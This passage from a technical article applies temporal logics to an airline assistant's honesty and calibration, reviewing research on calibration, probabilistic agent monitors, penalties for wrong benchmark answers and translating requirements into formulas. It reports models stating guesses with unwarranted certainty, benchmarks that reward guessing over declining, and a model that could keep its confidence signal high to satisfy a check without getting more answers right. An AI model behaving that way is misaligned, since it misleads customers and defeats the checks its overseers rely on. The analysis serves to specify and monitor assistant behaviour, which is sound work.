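A program can also bound the robustness before the answer ends. Deshmukh and colleagues compute an interval that contains every robustness value the finished trace could have. Since e − g lies between −1 and 1, the margin at any future step lies between −0.80 and 1.20. After two sentences the lowest margin so far is 0.10, so the final robustness is between −0.80 and 0.10, and the answer can still pass or fail. After the third sentence the interval runs from −0.80 to −0.20, which is entirely negative, so the answer has failed regardless of the fourth sentence.

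The size of a negative value is harder to interpret when a formula mixes signals. Take the rule that once the evidence drops below 0.6, the assistant must come down to a confidence of 0.7 or less in the same sentence or the next:

`G(g < 0.6 → F[0,1] e ≤ 0.7)`

At step 3, the evidence is 0.05 below its limit. The lowest confidence in that sentence and the next is 0.80, which is 0.10 too high. The robustness is the larger of −0.05 and −0.10, which is −0.05. The violation looks small because the rule would not have applied if the evidence had been slightly better, but the assistant's wording missed its own limit by 0.10.

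### Where the two numbers could come from

Expressed confidence is a property of the wording, so the natural measure is how sure a sentence sounds to readers. An airline could ask people to rate common phrases from 0 to 1 and have a program look them up, or train a classifier on such ratings. Asking the model for a number is easier but gives a different result. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box. If the story rules out only the white box, the model shouldn't be certain that the pencil is in the blue one. In 300 such stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, with only a 5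 counted as certain. This is one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, but the result is a good reason to take e from the words that the customer reads.

The same stories show how to set g in a test. If two boxes remain and both are equally likely, the evidence for "it is in the blue box" is 0.5. If only the blue box remains, it is 1. On a live system, g has to come from a support checker, and the checkers described earlier return only a few grades. If full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0, the rule `G(e − g ≤ 0.2)` allows any wording for a fully supported sentence, wording with e up to 0.7 for a partly supported one, and almost no assertion without support. A value such as 0.55 suggests more precision than an airline is likely to have.

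Robustness shows whether such imprecision could change the verdict. If e and g are each wrong by at most 0.05, their difference is wrong by at most 0.10, and so is the minimum over the steps. The answer with a robustness of −0.20 is therefore still a violation. A robustness of −0.08 would leave the verdict uncertain, and the airline could send such answers to a person.

Subtracting g from e also assumes that the two scales match, so that wording scored 0.8 suits evidence scored 0.8. A specifier who doubts this can check only whether each signal rises or falls. If Δ is the change since the previous sentence, `G(Δg < 0 → Δe ≤ 0)` requires the assistant not to sound surer when its evidence gets weaker. The refund answer breaks this rule too, because at step 3 the confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.95 while the evidence falls from 0.80 to 0.55. But an assistant that sounds equally certain throughout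 satisfies the rule, however weak its evidence is.

Token probability isn't e, because customers never see it and it can be high for a hedge, though it looks like a convenient substitute for either signal because the model computes it anyway. It is the probability that the model gives to each piece of text, given everything before it. When Mazzaccara and colleagues had the model answer in words, it put almost all its probability on "might" or "could", which express doubt, in most of the uncertain stories.

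Token probability isn't g either, since a model can assign high probability to a false sentence that no page supports. Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025), in *Temporalizing Confidence*, give an example from a school exam. The question is whether x > −9 is necessary, sufficient or both for the angle between the vectors (2, 3) and (x, 6) to be acute. The model answered "both", with a confidence of 0.99 computed from its token probabilities. The condition is only necessary, because at x = 4 the vectors point the same way and the angle is zero.

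### Hand-written formulas for mathematical reasoning

Mao and colleagues wanted a better estimate of whether an answer is right. They asked the model Qwen-7B to reason step by step and obtained a confidence c for every step in three ways: from token probabilities, from the model's assessment of itself, and from its internal states. They then wrote three formulas by hand:

- `F(c > τ)`: the confidence rises above τ at some point.
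- `G(Δc ≥ −ε)`: the confidence never drops by more than ε in one step.
- `G(|Δc| ≤ δ)`: the confidence never changes by more than δ in one step.

The confidence in the whole answer was the robustness of a formula, with negative values set to zero. Some versions first smoothed the signal. One method, causal minimum smoothing, caps each step at the lowest earlier value plus a small margin, so low confidence at an early step limits the confidence at every later step.

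The test set came from the mathematics questions in China's university entrance exams from 2010 to 2022. The researchers took 432 multiple-choice questions and had each one rewritten twice, which gave 1,296 problems. They scored each method mainly by its *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

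ECE = Σ (bin size / number of answers) × |share right − average confidence|

A bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and 70% right answers has a gap of 0.2. Lower is better, and 0 means that confidence matches accuracy on average.

| Method | From token probabilities | From self-assessment | From internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence from a single step | 0.324 | 0.692 | 0.694 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.246 | 0.158 | 0.173 |
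| Histogram binning | 0.139 | 0.095 | 0.185 |
| Average over the steps | 0.141 | 0.542 | 0.603 |
| Average after causal minimum smoothing | 0.107 | 0.486 | 0.579 |
| Best STL version | 0.114 | 0.076 | 0.056 |

Temperature scaling and histogram binning are standard ways to correct confidence scores using answers already known to be right or wrong. They are the fairest comparison for STL, because the researchers also used such answers to choose τ, ε and δ. STL did better than both in every column, though the last row shows the best of 15 combinations of formula and smoothing. With token probabilities, a smoothed average without any formula did slightly better than STL.

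The second formula's ECE of 0.056 is weak evidence that its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The formula's robustness is ε plus the smallest change in confidence, so every answer scores about ε if the model's confidence hardly moves. A search for the best ε can then settle on the share of questions the model gets right, which brings the ECE close to zero even though right and wrong answers score about the same.

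The paper's Brier scores also fit this explanation. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Always giving a confidence of 0.5 results in a score of 0.25. In the paper's table, the version with the lowest ECE scored 0.253 (the text wrongly repeats 0.056), so it did no better than that constant guess.

### Formulas learned from right and wrong answers

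In the sequel, *Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026), a program finds the formulas. The signal s is now the mean token probability of each reasoning step. The program starts from 14 simple templates, such as `G[a,b](s ≥ μ)`, and adjusts their bounds and thresholds so that robustness separates right answers from wrong ones as well as possible. It then combines the best templates with "and", "or" and further temporal operators. Some of the resulting formulas describe patterns typical of right answers, where the signal starts high, ends high, never falls below μ or never drops sharply. Others describe patterns typical of wrong answers, where the signal is low at some point, ends low, drops sharply, or is low at one point and high at another.

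The program turns a robustness ρ into a probability by applying an S-shaped function to αρ + β, where α and β are also learned. In the main version, a small neural network takes each question and its confidence signal as input and sets the thresholds, time bounds, α and β for that question.

The researchers tested three models on four sets of multiple-choice or two-option questions: science (SciQ), cause and effect (CLadder), Chinese exam mathematics, and a mix of hard reasoning tasks (BBH). The table gives the ECE of the main version, with that of the best of four baselines in brackets. The baselines are a plain average over tokens, a relevance-weighted average, the model's self-assessment, and agreement among repeated answers.

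| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.005 (0.010) | 0.048 (0.044) | 0.054 (0.043) |
| CLadder | 0.035 (0.200) | 0.018 (0.096) | 0.009 (0.179) |
| Mathematics | 0.109 (0.091) | 0.131 (0.136) | 0.103 (0.292) |
| BBH | 0.052 (0.197) | 0.039 (0.186) | 0.012 (0.242) |

The learned formulas performed best in nine of the twelve cases, often by a wide margin. The table omits a fifth baseline, InternalInspector, because some of its published figures contradict each other. On BBH with Gemma, its reported ECE is 0.995 and its reported Brier score is 0.001, but a Brier score cannot be lower than the square of the ECE.

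These four baselines had no correction like temperature scaling, so part of the gain may come from the labelled answers rather than the temporal patterns. AUROC helps to separate the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama on CLadder has the second-lowest ECE in the table, 0.009, so its scores are right on average, but its AUROC of 0.519 means they barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

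On BBH, the formulas raised the AUROC from 0.54 for the plain average to 0.65 with Qwen, and from 0.55 to 0.66 with Gemma. On CLadder, the gains were about 0.02 or less, and on mathematics with Qwen the plain average scored higher, at 0.80 against 0.78 for the formulas.

### One threshold for every question

Mao and colleagues also asked how far such formulas carry over to new tasks. For each pair of question sets, they divided the number of formulas found in both by the number found in either. Depending on the model, this overlap averaged 0.47 to 0.55 for right answers and 0.74 to 0.81 for wrong answers. At least in their token probabilities, models seem to go wrong in similar ways on different tasks.

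A direct test mostly supports this. The researchers applied formulas learned on BBH to the other three sets. In eight of nine cases, using only the wrong-answer formulas gave a lower ECE than using both kinds. With Qwen on CLadder, for example, the ECE was 0.084 with the wrong-answer formulas and 0.258 with both. Formulas learned on CLadder itself did better, at 0.057.

The formulas' numbers carried over less well. When the researchers kept a formula's structure and fitted its parameters to single questions, the best thresholds differed considerably between questions, while the time bounds stayed fairly stable. The pattern "confidence drops sharply at some point" may therefore recur across all questions, but how large a drop is suspicious depends on the question. An airline that flags every answer whose signal falls below 0.7 would flag sound answers to some questions and miss bad answers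 to others.

Grouping similar questions may not solve this. The BBH questions resembled each other more than the CLadder questions did, yet their best thresholds varied more. Separate limits for baggage and refunds could still help, but the airline would have to test that.

Fixing thresholds for a whole question set makes calibration only modestly worse on average than setting them per question, even if the fixed thresholds are wrong for many single questions. With fixed thresholds, Qwen's ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.057 on CLadder and from 0.052 to 0.057 on BBH. In mathematics, fixed thresholds were better for two of the three models. An airline can also publish a fixed limit for anyone to check answers against, an advantage that calibration scores don't measure. A limit that a neural network sets anew for each question is hard to state in advance.

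### Predicting an error and stating a duty

`G(s ≥ μ)` and `G(e − g ≤ 0.2)` have a similar form but different purposes. If the first fails, the answer is more likely to be wrong, and the evidence for this link is a record of right and wrong answers. The second states what the assistant owes the customer. The promise of a full refund at step 3 would break this rule even if it came true, because the sentence was too sure for its evidence. An assistant that repeats an outdated check-in time from the airline's own page keeps the rule, even though the time is wrong.

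Confusing the two can make an assistant worse. Suppose the airline repairs the refund answer by lowering the third sentence to 0.60 ("You will probably get the full fare back"), so that e = (0.90, 0.90, 0.60, 0.80). The robustness of the duty rises from −0.20 to 0.10. But if the airline applies the hand-written formula against sharp drops to expressed confidence, with ε = 0.1, its robustness falls from −0.05 to −0.20, because the assistant now expresses less confidence in the middle of its answer, as the airline wanted. Prohibiting the learned pattern of low confidence at one point and high confidence at another would be just as bad, because it would flag an assistant that begins with a doubt, opens the refund page and then speaks firmly.

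Training also affects the two differently. A model that learns to keep its token probabilities high will satisfy `G(s ≥ μ)` without getting more answers right, and the formula will stop predicting errors. To keep e close to g, a model has to hedge or find better evidence, and either helps the customer as long as the labeller measures both signals honestly.

This affects how to choose the thresholds. For a predictor, the best μ is the one that separates right from wrong answers in the data, but the 0.2 in the duty is a tolerance, which can't be set from a record of right answers. It should be larger than the measurement error, or the rule will mostly detect noise. Beyond that, it depends on how much harm overconfidence does, so the airline might allow 0.2 for seat maps and 0.1 for visa rules. The airline can also ask people which sentences sound too sure for their sources and see which tolerance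 agrees best with their judgments. Trying several tolerances takes little computation, because the robustness of the refund answer is θ − 0.40 for any tolerance θ, so the answer fails whenever θ is below 0.40.

A predictor can still be useful inside a duty. Let `risk` be true when the learned formulas give a draft answer a low score, let `look` mean that the assistant opens a page on the question, and let `send` mean that it sends the answer. The rule

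`G(risk → (¬send U look))`

requires the assistant to consult a page before it sends a doubtful answer. Even a mediocre predictor may be good enough for this, since a false alarm costs only one search.

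## Requirements about rates, calibration and knowledge

The rules so far give a verdict on one conversation, even the ones with numbers in them. An airline may also want things that no single conversation can settle. It may accept an occasional invention as long as inventions are rare, or want claims stated with 90% confidence to be true nine times out of ten, or forbid guesses presented as knowledge. Each of these needs something that LTL lacks:

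| Requirement | What someone has to look at | What LTL lacks |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of conversations contain no unsupported claim | All the ways a conversation could go, and their probabilities | Branching time and probability |
| At most 1% of the past hour's claims were unsupported | A stretch of the log | Counting |
| Claims stated at 90% confidence are true 90% of the time | Claims from many conversations | Comparison between runs, and probability |
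| A reworded question gets the same answer | Two conversations | Comparison between runs |
| The assistant states only what it knows | Every situation that looks the same to the assistant | An operator for knowledge |

### Nine clean conversations in ten

An LTL formula describes a single sequence of steps, while a *branching-time* logic describes a tree whose paths are the different ways the conversation could go. Computation tree logic (CTL) puts one of two letters in front of every temporal operator: A for "on every path from here" and E for "on at least one path from here".

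CTL's quantifier E expresses what could happen, which LTL can't. At step 1 of the airline transcript, `EX open(r)` is true if the assistant could open the refund page next, whether or not it does. The transcript records only what the assistant did, so a program has to evaluate CTL formulas on a model of the assistant's possible states and the moves between them.

Let `uns` be true at a step where the assistant states a claim that no page opened so far supports. `AG ¬uns` forbids unsupported claims on every path. This is too strict for a language model, which chooses its words partly at random and gives almost any sentence some tiny probability. Some path will contain an unsupported claim, so practically every assistant fails the requirement.

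Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces A and E with a bound on probability:

`P≥0.9 [G ¬uns]`

This formula requires the paths without an unsupported claim to have a combined probability of at least 0.9. Suppose each claim is unsupported with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. Then 100 claims are all supported with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, and the assistant just passes. With 106 claims it fails, and with 200 the probability is 82%. To pass with 200 claims, it would need to make at most about one unsupported claim in 1,900. The same assistant can therefore pass on short conversations and fail on long ones, so the airline should specify the conversation length.

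No single transcript can violate this requirement, because it allows inventions in one conversation in ten. The airline can estimate the share of clean conversations from a sample. If 930 of 1,000 sampled conversations are clean, the true share is probably between 91% and 95%, and the assistant passes. If 93 of 100 are clean, the range is about 88% to 98%, which is too wide to show whether the assistant passes. Kekatos and colleagues list this approach as statistical model checking and note that it gives a weaker guarantee than an exact calculation. Labelling errors also distort the estimate, because false alarms add up over a long conversation.

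### A Markov chain learned from traces

An exact calculation needs a model that gives the probability of each move from one state to another. The usual choice is a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one.

For example, suppose the assistant has just opened a page that contradicts b. At each step it corrects b with probability 0.5, does something else with probability 0.4, or loses the customer with probability 0.1. Let p be the probability that it ever corrects b. After "something else" the situation is the same as before, so

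p = 0.5 + 0.4p

and p = 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. The assistant therefore fails `P≥0.9 [F fix(b)]` in this state, and a program can know this before the conversation ends.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a monitor for agents. A domain expert specifies which states are unsafe, such as a stove left on for too long with the agent out of the kitchen. The program reduces every recorded moment to a list of true and false values, such as "stove on" and "agent in the kitchen", and counts how often one list follows another. In the stove example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of about 17%. The program also adds 1 to the count of every move that is possible in principle, so that a move missing from the sample doesn't get probability zero.

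While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the agent's current state and computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from that state onward. If the probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. With θ = 0.9, a probability of 0.86 would trigger an intervention.

Deadlines need extra states. For a rule such as `G(con(b) → F[0,2] fix(b))`, the program adds a countdown that starts with the contradiction, returns to idle with the correction, and moves to a violation state if time runs out. The rule then says that the chain never reaches the violation state. (The countdown as published allows one step more than the formula. This hardly matters for the traffic rules with limits of 100 or 200 steps, but the airline's limit of two steps would become three.)

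Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and 30 traces per task to build each chain:

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The warning is clearly the better option. It cut unsafe outcomes by about two-thirds and kept four-fifths of the completed tasks. The strictest stopping rule made the agent very safe, but mainly by preventing it from doing anything. Dantas and colleagues cite the result for warnings, but they gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty grade, usually because the claim rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

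The second test used a driving simulator, which contains no language model. The abstract's figure of warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation comes from θ = 0.7, where the monitor also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and the longest warning was 15.84 seconds, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation.

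Thirty traces are also far too few for a guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that the household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces to be 95% sure that the computed probability is within 0.1 of the true one. Even then, an airline couldn't be sure that a requirement of 0.9 was met, because the true probability could be 0.85 when the computed one is 0.95.

The Markov assumption is a bigger concern for conversations. At step 4 of the airline transcript, the assistant answers a question about seats. If the state records only `seat`, it is the same as in a conversation where nothing has gone wrong, and the chain has no record that b still needs correcting. The specifier has to include "b contradicted and not yet corrected" in the state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a state description can leave out such dependencies, and that their statistical guarantee doesn't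 cover the resulting errors.

### Error rates over a moving window

An airline monitoring a live system may prefer a rule about recent history, such as "at most 1% of the claims in the past hour were unsupported". It could join all its conversations into one long trace and try to express the rule with past-time operators. Kekatos and colleagues point out that past-time LTL can't express such rules naturally, because it can't add up numbers.

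If the window has a fixed number of steps, the rule can be written as an LTL formula. "At most two unsupported claims in the last 100 steps" means that no three of those steps all contain an unsupported claim. Writing this out directly takes one condition for every choice of three steps, or 161,700 conditions. A one-hour window is harder to handle because it may contain any number of claims, and a monitor built from an LTL formula has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep an unbounded count. Kekatos and colleagues suggest a first-order temporal logic that can aggregate values, or a language for computing on streams of data. An ordinary program with two counters would also work for this rule.

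A windowed rate measures the assistant's recent behavior, which can differ from the underlying probabilities that PCTL describes. Suppose the assistant makes unsupported claims at a true rate of 1%, and an alarm goes off when more than 2% of the last 200 claims were unsupported. About one window in twenty will trigger the alarm by chance. A smaller window responds faster to changes in the rate but produces more of these alarms.

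### Calibration across conversations

Kalai and colleagues recall Dawid's 1982 definition of calibration for weather forecasts. For every probability t, it should rain on about a fraction t of the days when the forecast chance of rain was t. Similarly, about 90% of the claims that the assistant states with 90% confidence should be true.

Suppose the assistant says "I'm 90% sure that customers can claim refunds after the flight", and this is false. The error doesn't violate calibration, because a calibrated assistant is wrong about one in ten such claims. No single 90% claim, true or false, can satisfy calibration either. Even 100 such claims give only a rough answer, since a calibrated assistant would usually get between 84 and 96 of them right. A single claim can violate strict calibration only if the assistant expresses complete certainty, such as by saying "I'm 100% sure", and is wrong.

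Calibration is therefore a property of a set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) built a general theory of such requirements in *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if every trace of the system is in that set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable *sets* of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is one of those sets. In one of their examples, from service contracts, "The mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second" is an ordinary property, because one slow execution violates it. "The mean response time over all executions is less than 1 second" is a hyperproperty, because fast executions can make up for a slow one. Calibration is like the second requirement, with the share of true claims in place of the mean response time. Checking calibration also requires knowing how often each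 conversation occurs, which a plain set of traces doesn't record.

The difference matters when an airline removes topics from its assistant. If every conversation obeyed the support rule before the change, the remaining conversations still do. Clarkson and Schneider show that a hyperproperty can fail after such a change. Suppose the assistant states 50 claims about baggage and 50 about refunds, all at 90% confidence. All the baggage claims and 40 of the refund claims are true, so 90% are true overall. If the airline then moves baggage questions to a web form, only 80% of the assistant's claims are true, but it still states them at 90% confidence. An airline should therefore check calibration separately for each topic it cares about.

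A model can also be well calibrated and still give very bad answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that gives every answer 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the largest possible calibration error if it is always right. They conclude that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination. For the airline, a calibration rule can only supplement the rule on unsupported claims.

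### The same answer to a reworded question

Some hyperproperties compare just two runs. An airline may require that customers get the same answer whether they ask "Can I get a refund after my flight?" or "Is it possible to claim my money back once I've travelled?" Either answer may look fine alone, and the fault appears only when the two are compared.

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which adds "for all traces" and "for some trace" to LTL. Ho, Zhou and Jones (2019) give an example from computer security, where I is the input and O the output:

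`∀πa ∀πb G(Ia = Ib) → G(Oa = Ob)`

Any two runs with the same inputs must have the same outputs. For the airline, let `ask(q)` be true for every wording of the refund question. If we consider only conversations about this one question, the rule could be

`∀πa ∀πb ((F ask(q)a ∧ F ask(q)b) → (F say(b)a ↔ F say(b)b))`

where the letter after each proposition says which conversation it belongs to. If the customer asks q in both conversations, the assistant must state claim b in both or in neither.

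The two Fs around `say(b)` are necessary. *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2020) sets out a semantics in which all the traces advance together, step by step. A rule of the form `G(say(b)a ↔ say(b)b)` would therefore compare each step of one conversation with the same step of the other, and would fail if the assistant opened one more page in the second conversation before giving the same answer.

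One pair of conversations is enough to show a violation of the two-run rule, unlike calibration, where later conversations can always make up for a bad record. The rule is probably still too strict as written, because a model that samples its words may give different answers to the same question. An airline would more sensibly require agreement in, say, 95% of pairs, which brings probability back in. "The same answer" also has to allow for context, since customers with different tickets may have different rights. Consistent answers can still be false, so an assistant that wrongly states b to every customer passes.

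### What the assistant knows

"Don't present a guess as knowledge" is easy to write if the logic has an operator for knowledge. *Epistemic* temporal logic adds K to LTL, and the rule for claim b becomes

`G(say(b) → K b)`

Here `b` means that customers can claim refunds after the flight. `K b` is true if `b` is true in every situation that the assistant can't tell apart from its own. The actual situation is always one of these, so the assistant can only know things that are true. The rule therefore bans both false claims and correct guesses.

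Suppose the airline could be one of two, one that allows refunds after the flight and one that doesn't. At step 2 of the transcript, the assistant has seen only the fare page, which would be the same for both. It knows neither b nor ¬b, so stating b breaks the rule. At step 3 the refund page rules out the first airline, so `K ¬b` becomes true. A claim b is therefore "refuted" when `K ¬b` holds and "unsupported" when neither `K b` nor `K ¬b` holds. Kekatos and colleagues propose an explicit epistemic treatment of this distinction for fact-checking.

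*A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) shows that quantifying over paths can express operators for knowledge. Path quantifiers are suitable because the knowledge operator K compares the actual run with all the others that look the same so far. One transcript is therefore not enough to check a requirement about knowledge, and someone has to supply the other runs.

What the assistant knows depends largely on the choice of those runs. In the example, it learned ¬b only because both airlines had accurate pages. If we add a third airline with an outdated refund page, the assistant at step 3 can't tell whether it is dealing with that airline, so it no longer knows ¬b. If any page could be outdated, the assistant never learns anything from a page. If every page is accurate and the assistant relies only on pages, `K b` means little more than `O sup(b)`.

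The designer of a simple machine can list its internal states and work out which situations lead to the same one. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model. If the model's state is just the text of the conversation, it counts as knowing that Paris is in France only if somebody has mentioned it. If its state includes everything it learned in training, the situations that lead to the same state are all the worlds in which training would have produced the same model, which no one can list.

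The standard K also assumes a perfect reasoner, so an agent that knows the fare rules and the date of a ticket knows everything that follows from them. Language models miss such consequences, and their answers can change with the wording of a question, as Kim and colleagues found. Even if somebody could compute `K b`, it might be true of an assistant that gets b wrong when a customer asks.

In practice, a specifier has to replace K with something a labeller can decide, such as `O sup(b)` or agreement among repeated answers. The formula with K is still useful as a record of what the substitute is supposed to stand for. A reviewer can then ask about cases where the two differ, such as an error that the model repeats every time.

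### The price of a wrong answer

An alternative to forbidding guesses is to make them lower a model's expected score. Kalai and colleagues argue that current benchmarks reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help, however unlikely it is to be right. Developers select and tune models by these scores, which encourages models to guess. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave very little.

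Their remedy is an old one from examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and declining earns 0. If the model is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

Answering is worthwhile if this is above 0, which means p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L)

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, set L / (1 + L) = t and solve for L:

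L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9.

Two OpenAI models show what the penalty changes. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without mentioning any penalty. The last two columns apply the formula to their results, in points per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 |
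|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it answered more than three-quarters of the questions incorrectly. A penalty of more than about 0.08 points per wrong answer puts the other model ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would have scored higher by not answering any questions.

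Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty for wrong answers, so the model can adjust. They call this an *open rubric*. When told that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 1.5% of the time instead of 63.2%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%.

They then tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice, compares its two answers, and declines if they disagree. Without a stated rubric, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models (Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised all four scores. It also helped with a stated penalty of zero, but there the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining, which is a different technique.

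Stating the penalty was not enough to stop overconfidence. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard because they kept answering questions they should have declined. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and they place much of the blame on other people's benchmarks. But their argument about incentives is simple arithmetic that anyone can check.

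An airline could adopt the penalty as a specification in two ways. One is to require that each answer state b only if the probability that b is true exceeds t. This rule resembles the threshold rules in signal temporal logic, but the transcript doesn't contain that probability, and a model's own estimate may be too high, as it evidently was for these four.

The other way is to set a pass mark for the average score. Suppose the airline chooses a penalty of L = 9 and requires an average of at least 0. With r right and w wrong answers, that means r ≥ 9w, so at least 90% of the answers must be right. Because this is a requirement on a rate, right answers to easy questions can offset wrong guesses on hard ones. An assistant that answers 900 questions about baggage correctly can invent 100 refund rules and still pass. The penalty discourages guessing only if the assistant tries to maximize its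 score. A pass mark therefore needs a separate limit for each topic. It also needs a requirement to answer, since an assistant that declines every question scores 0 and would otherwise pass.

The scheme sorts every reply into right, wrong or declined, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it has no category for replies such as "I would guess". An assistant that says "You can probably claim a refund, but check before you fly" has given the customer something useful even if the answer turns out to be no, and the airline has to decide whether to deduct 9 points for it. The airline also has to choose t. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, so a single penalty won't suit every question. A 9-point penalty may be enough for questions about seat maps, but for visa rules the airline might want 99% confidence, which requires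 a penalty of 99 points for each wrong answer.

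## Translating requirements automatically and checking the formulas

A language model can produce a formula for any sentence within seconds, so an airline with several hundred rules for its assistant doesn't have to write every formula by hand. But a wrong formula usually looks just like a correct one. If the model writes U where the rule needs W, the result is still well-formed LTL, and a monitor will apply it to every conversation without reporting an error.

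### From sentence to formula

The simplest method is direct prompting. The prompt contains the sentence, a list of operators and often a proposition for each phrase, and the model replies with a formula. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried direct prompting with GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. The model found 98.5% of the propositions but often combined them wrongly, and only 49 of its formulas (43.8%) had the right meaning.

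Their own system, Req2LTL, has the model build a tree instead. Each node is a scope such as "globally" or "eventually", a relation such as "and" or "until", or an atomic proposition. The model first picks the scope of the whole sentence, then splits the rest into smaller clauses until only propositions remain. "Whenever a page contradicts b, the assistant eventually corrects b" becomes

globally( if con(b) then eventually( fix(b) ) )

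An ordinary program then checks that every node has the right number of branches and uses fixed rules to turn the tree into `G(con(b) → F fix(b))`. This raised GPT-4o's share of correct formulas to 88.4%. The share was only 58.9% when the model had to produce the whole tree at once, so the tree helped mainly because the model built it in stages.

These scores depend on reference formulas that experts wrote, and one of those looks wrong. It formalizes the requirement that while a navigation system uses two sensor modules, it must average their readings unless it switches to one module or the GPS signal returns. Let `dual` mean that both modules are in use, `avg` that the system averages, and `stop` that it switches or the signal returns. GPT-4o wrote `G((dual ∧ ¬stop) → avg)`, and Ma and colleagues marked it wrong because their reference was `G(dual → (avg U stop))`. But U requires `stop`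 to happen eventually, so a spacecraft whose modules both keep working and whose GPS signal never returns violates the reference. The reference should use W, which doesn't require `stop` to happen. With W, the two formulas are true of the same traces as long as both modules stay in use until `stop`, so GPT-4o's answer was arguably better than the reference.

Another approach limits what the model can write. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses small models that a company can run on its own computers. While the model writes a formula, a program blocks any next token that would break LTL's grammar. The system also adds translated examples of similar sentences to the prompt, sends the parser's error messages back to the model, and checks whether all the formulas can be true together.

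Enforcing the grammar produced more valid formulas but not more correct ones. On 70 requirements, the model Mistral-Nemo-12B alone wrote valid formulas in 51% of cases and correct ones in 31%. With the grammar in the prompt and the blocking on, 86% were valid but only 27% were correct. A grammar can rule out a U with nothing on its left, but it allows both G and F, even when only one of them matches the requirement. Adding the similar examples raised the correct share to 67%.

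When a sentence is ambiguous, the system follows the reading used in the stored example. In "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", the condition could be that both a and b are false or that at least one is. An airline could therefore store examples that reflect its own decisions about words such as "until". Following stored examples can also inflate test scores. In a set of 36 hard requirements, 15 had the same pattern as a stored example. When the researchers removed the overlapping examples, accuracy fell from 75% to 50%, or to 64% if other plausible readings also counted as correct.

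Those 36 requirements come from nl2spec, a system that Cosler and colleagues published in 2023. It lets a user correct one piece of a translation. Besides the formula, the model returns a list of phrases from the sentence, each with its piece of the formula. If the model translates "not until" as U, the user changes that entry and the model rebuilds the formula. According to figures that Andresel and colleagues quote, such corrections raised accuracy on the hard set from 44% to 86% with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. But the user needs some skill in reading LTL to recognise the wrong piece.

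### Six tasks and seven models

Danso and colleagues tested seven models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, on six tasks. Most of the sentences the models had to translate come from *Little Tricky Logic*, the study of human misconceptions about LTL, and others come from textbooks.

They used three prompt formats. The minimal format briefly describes the task and, for translation, lists the operators. The detailed format adds LTL's full grammar and the meaning of every operator. The Python format defines a piece of code for each operator, and the model completes a line such as

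`Always(LImplies(con_b, Eventually(fix_b)))`

They tried each format without examples, with three examples, and with one round in which the model revised its own answer. The table gives average scores out of 100, using F1 for finding propositions and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Test items | Minimal | Detailed | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
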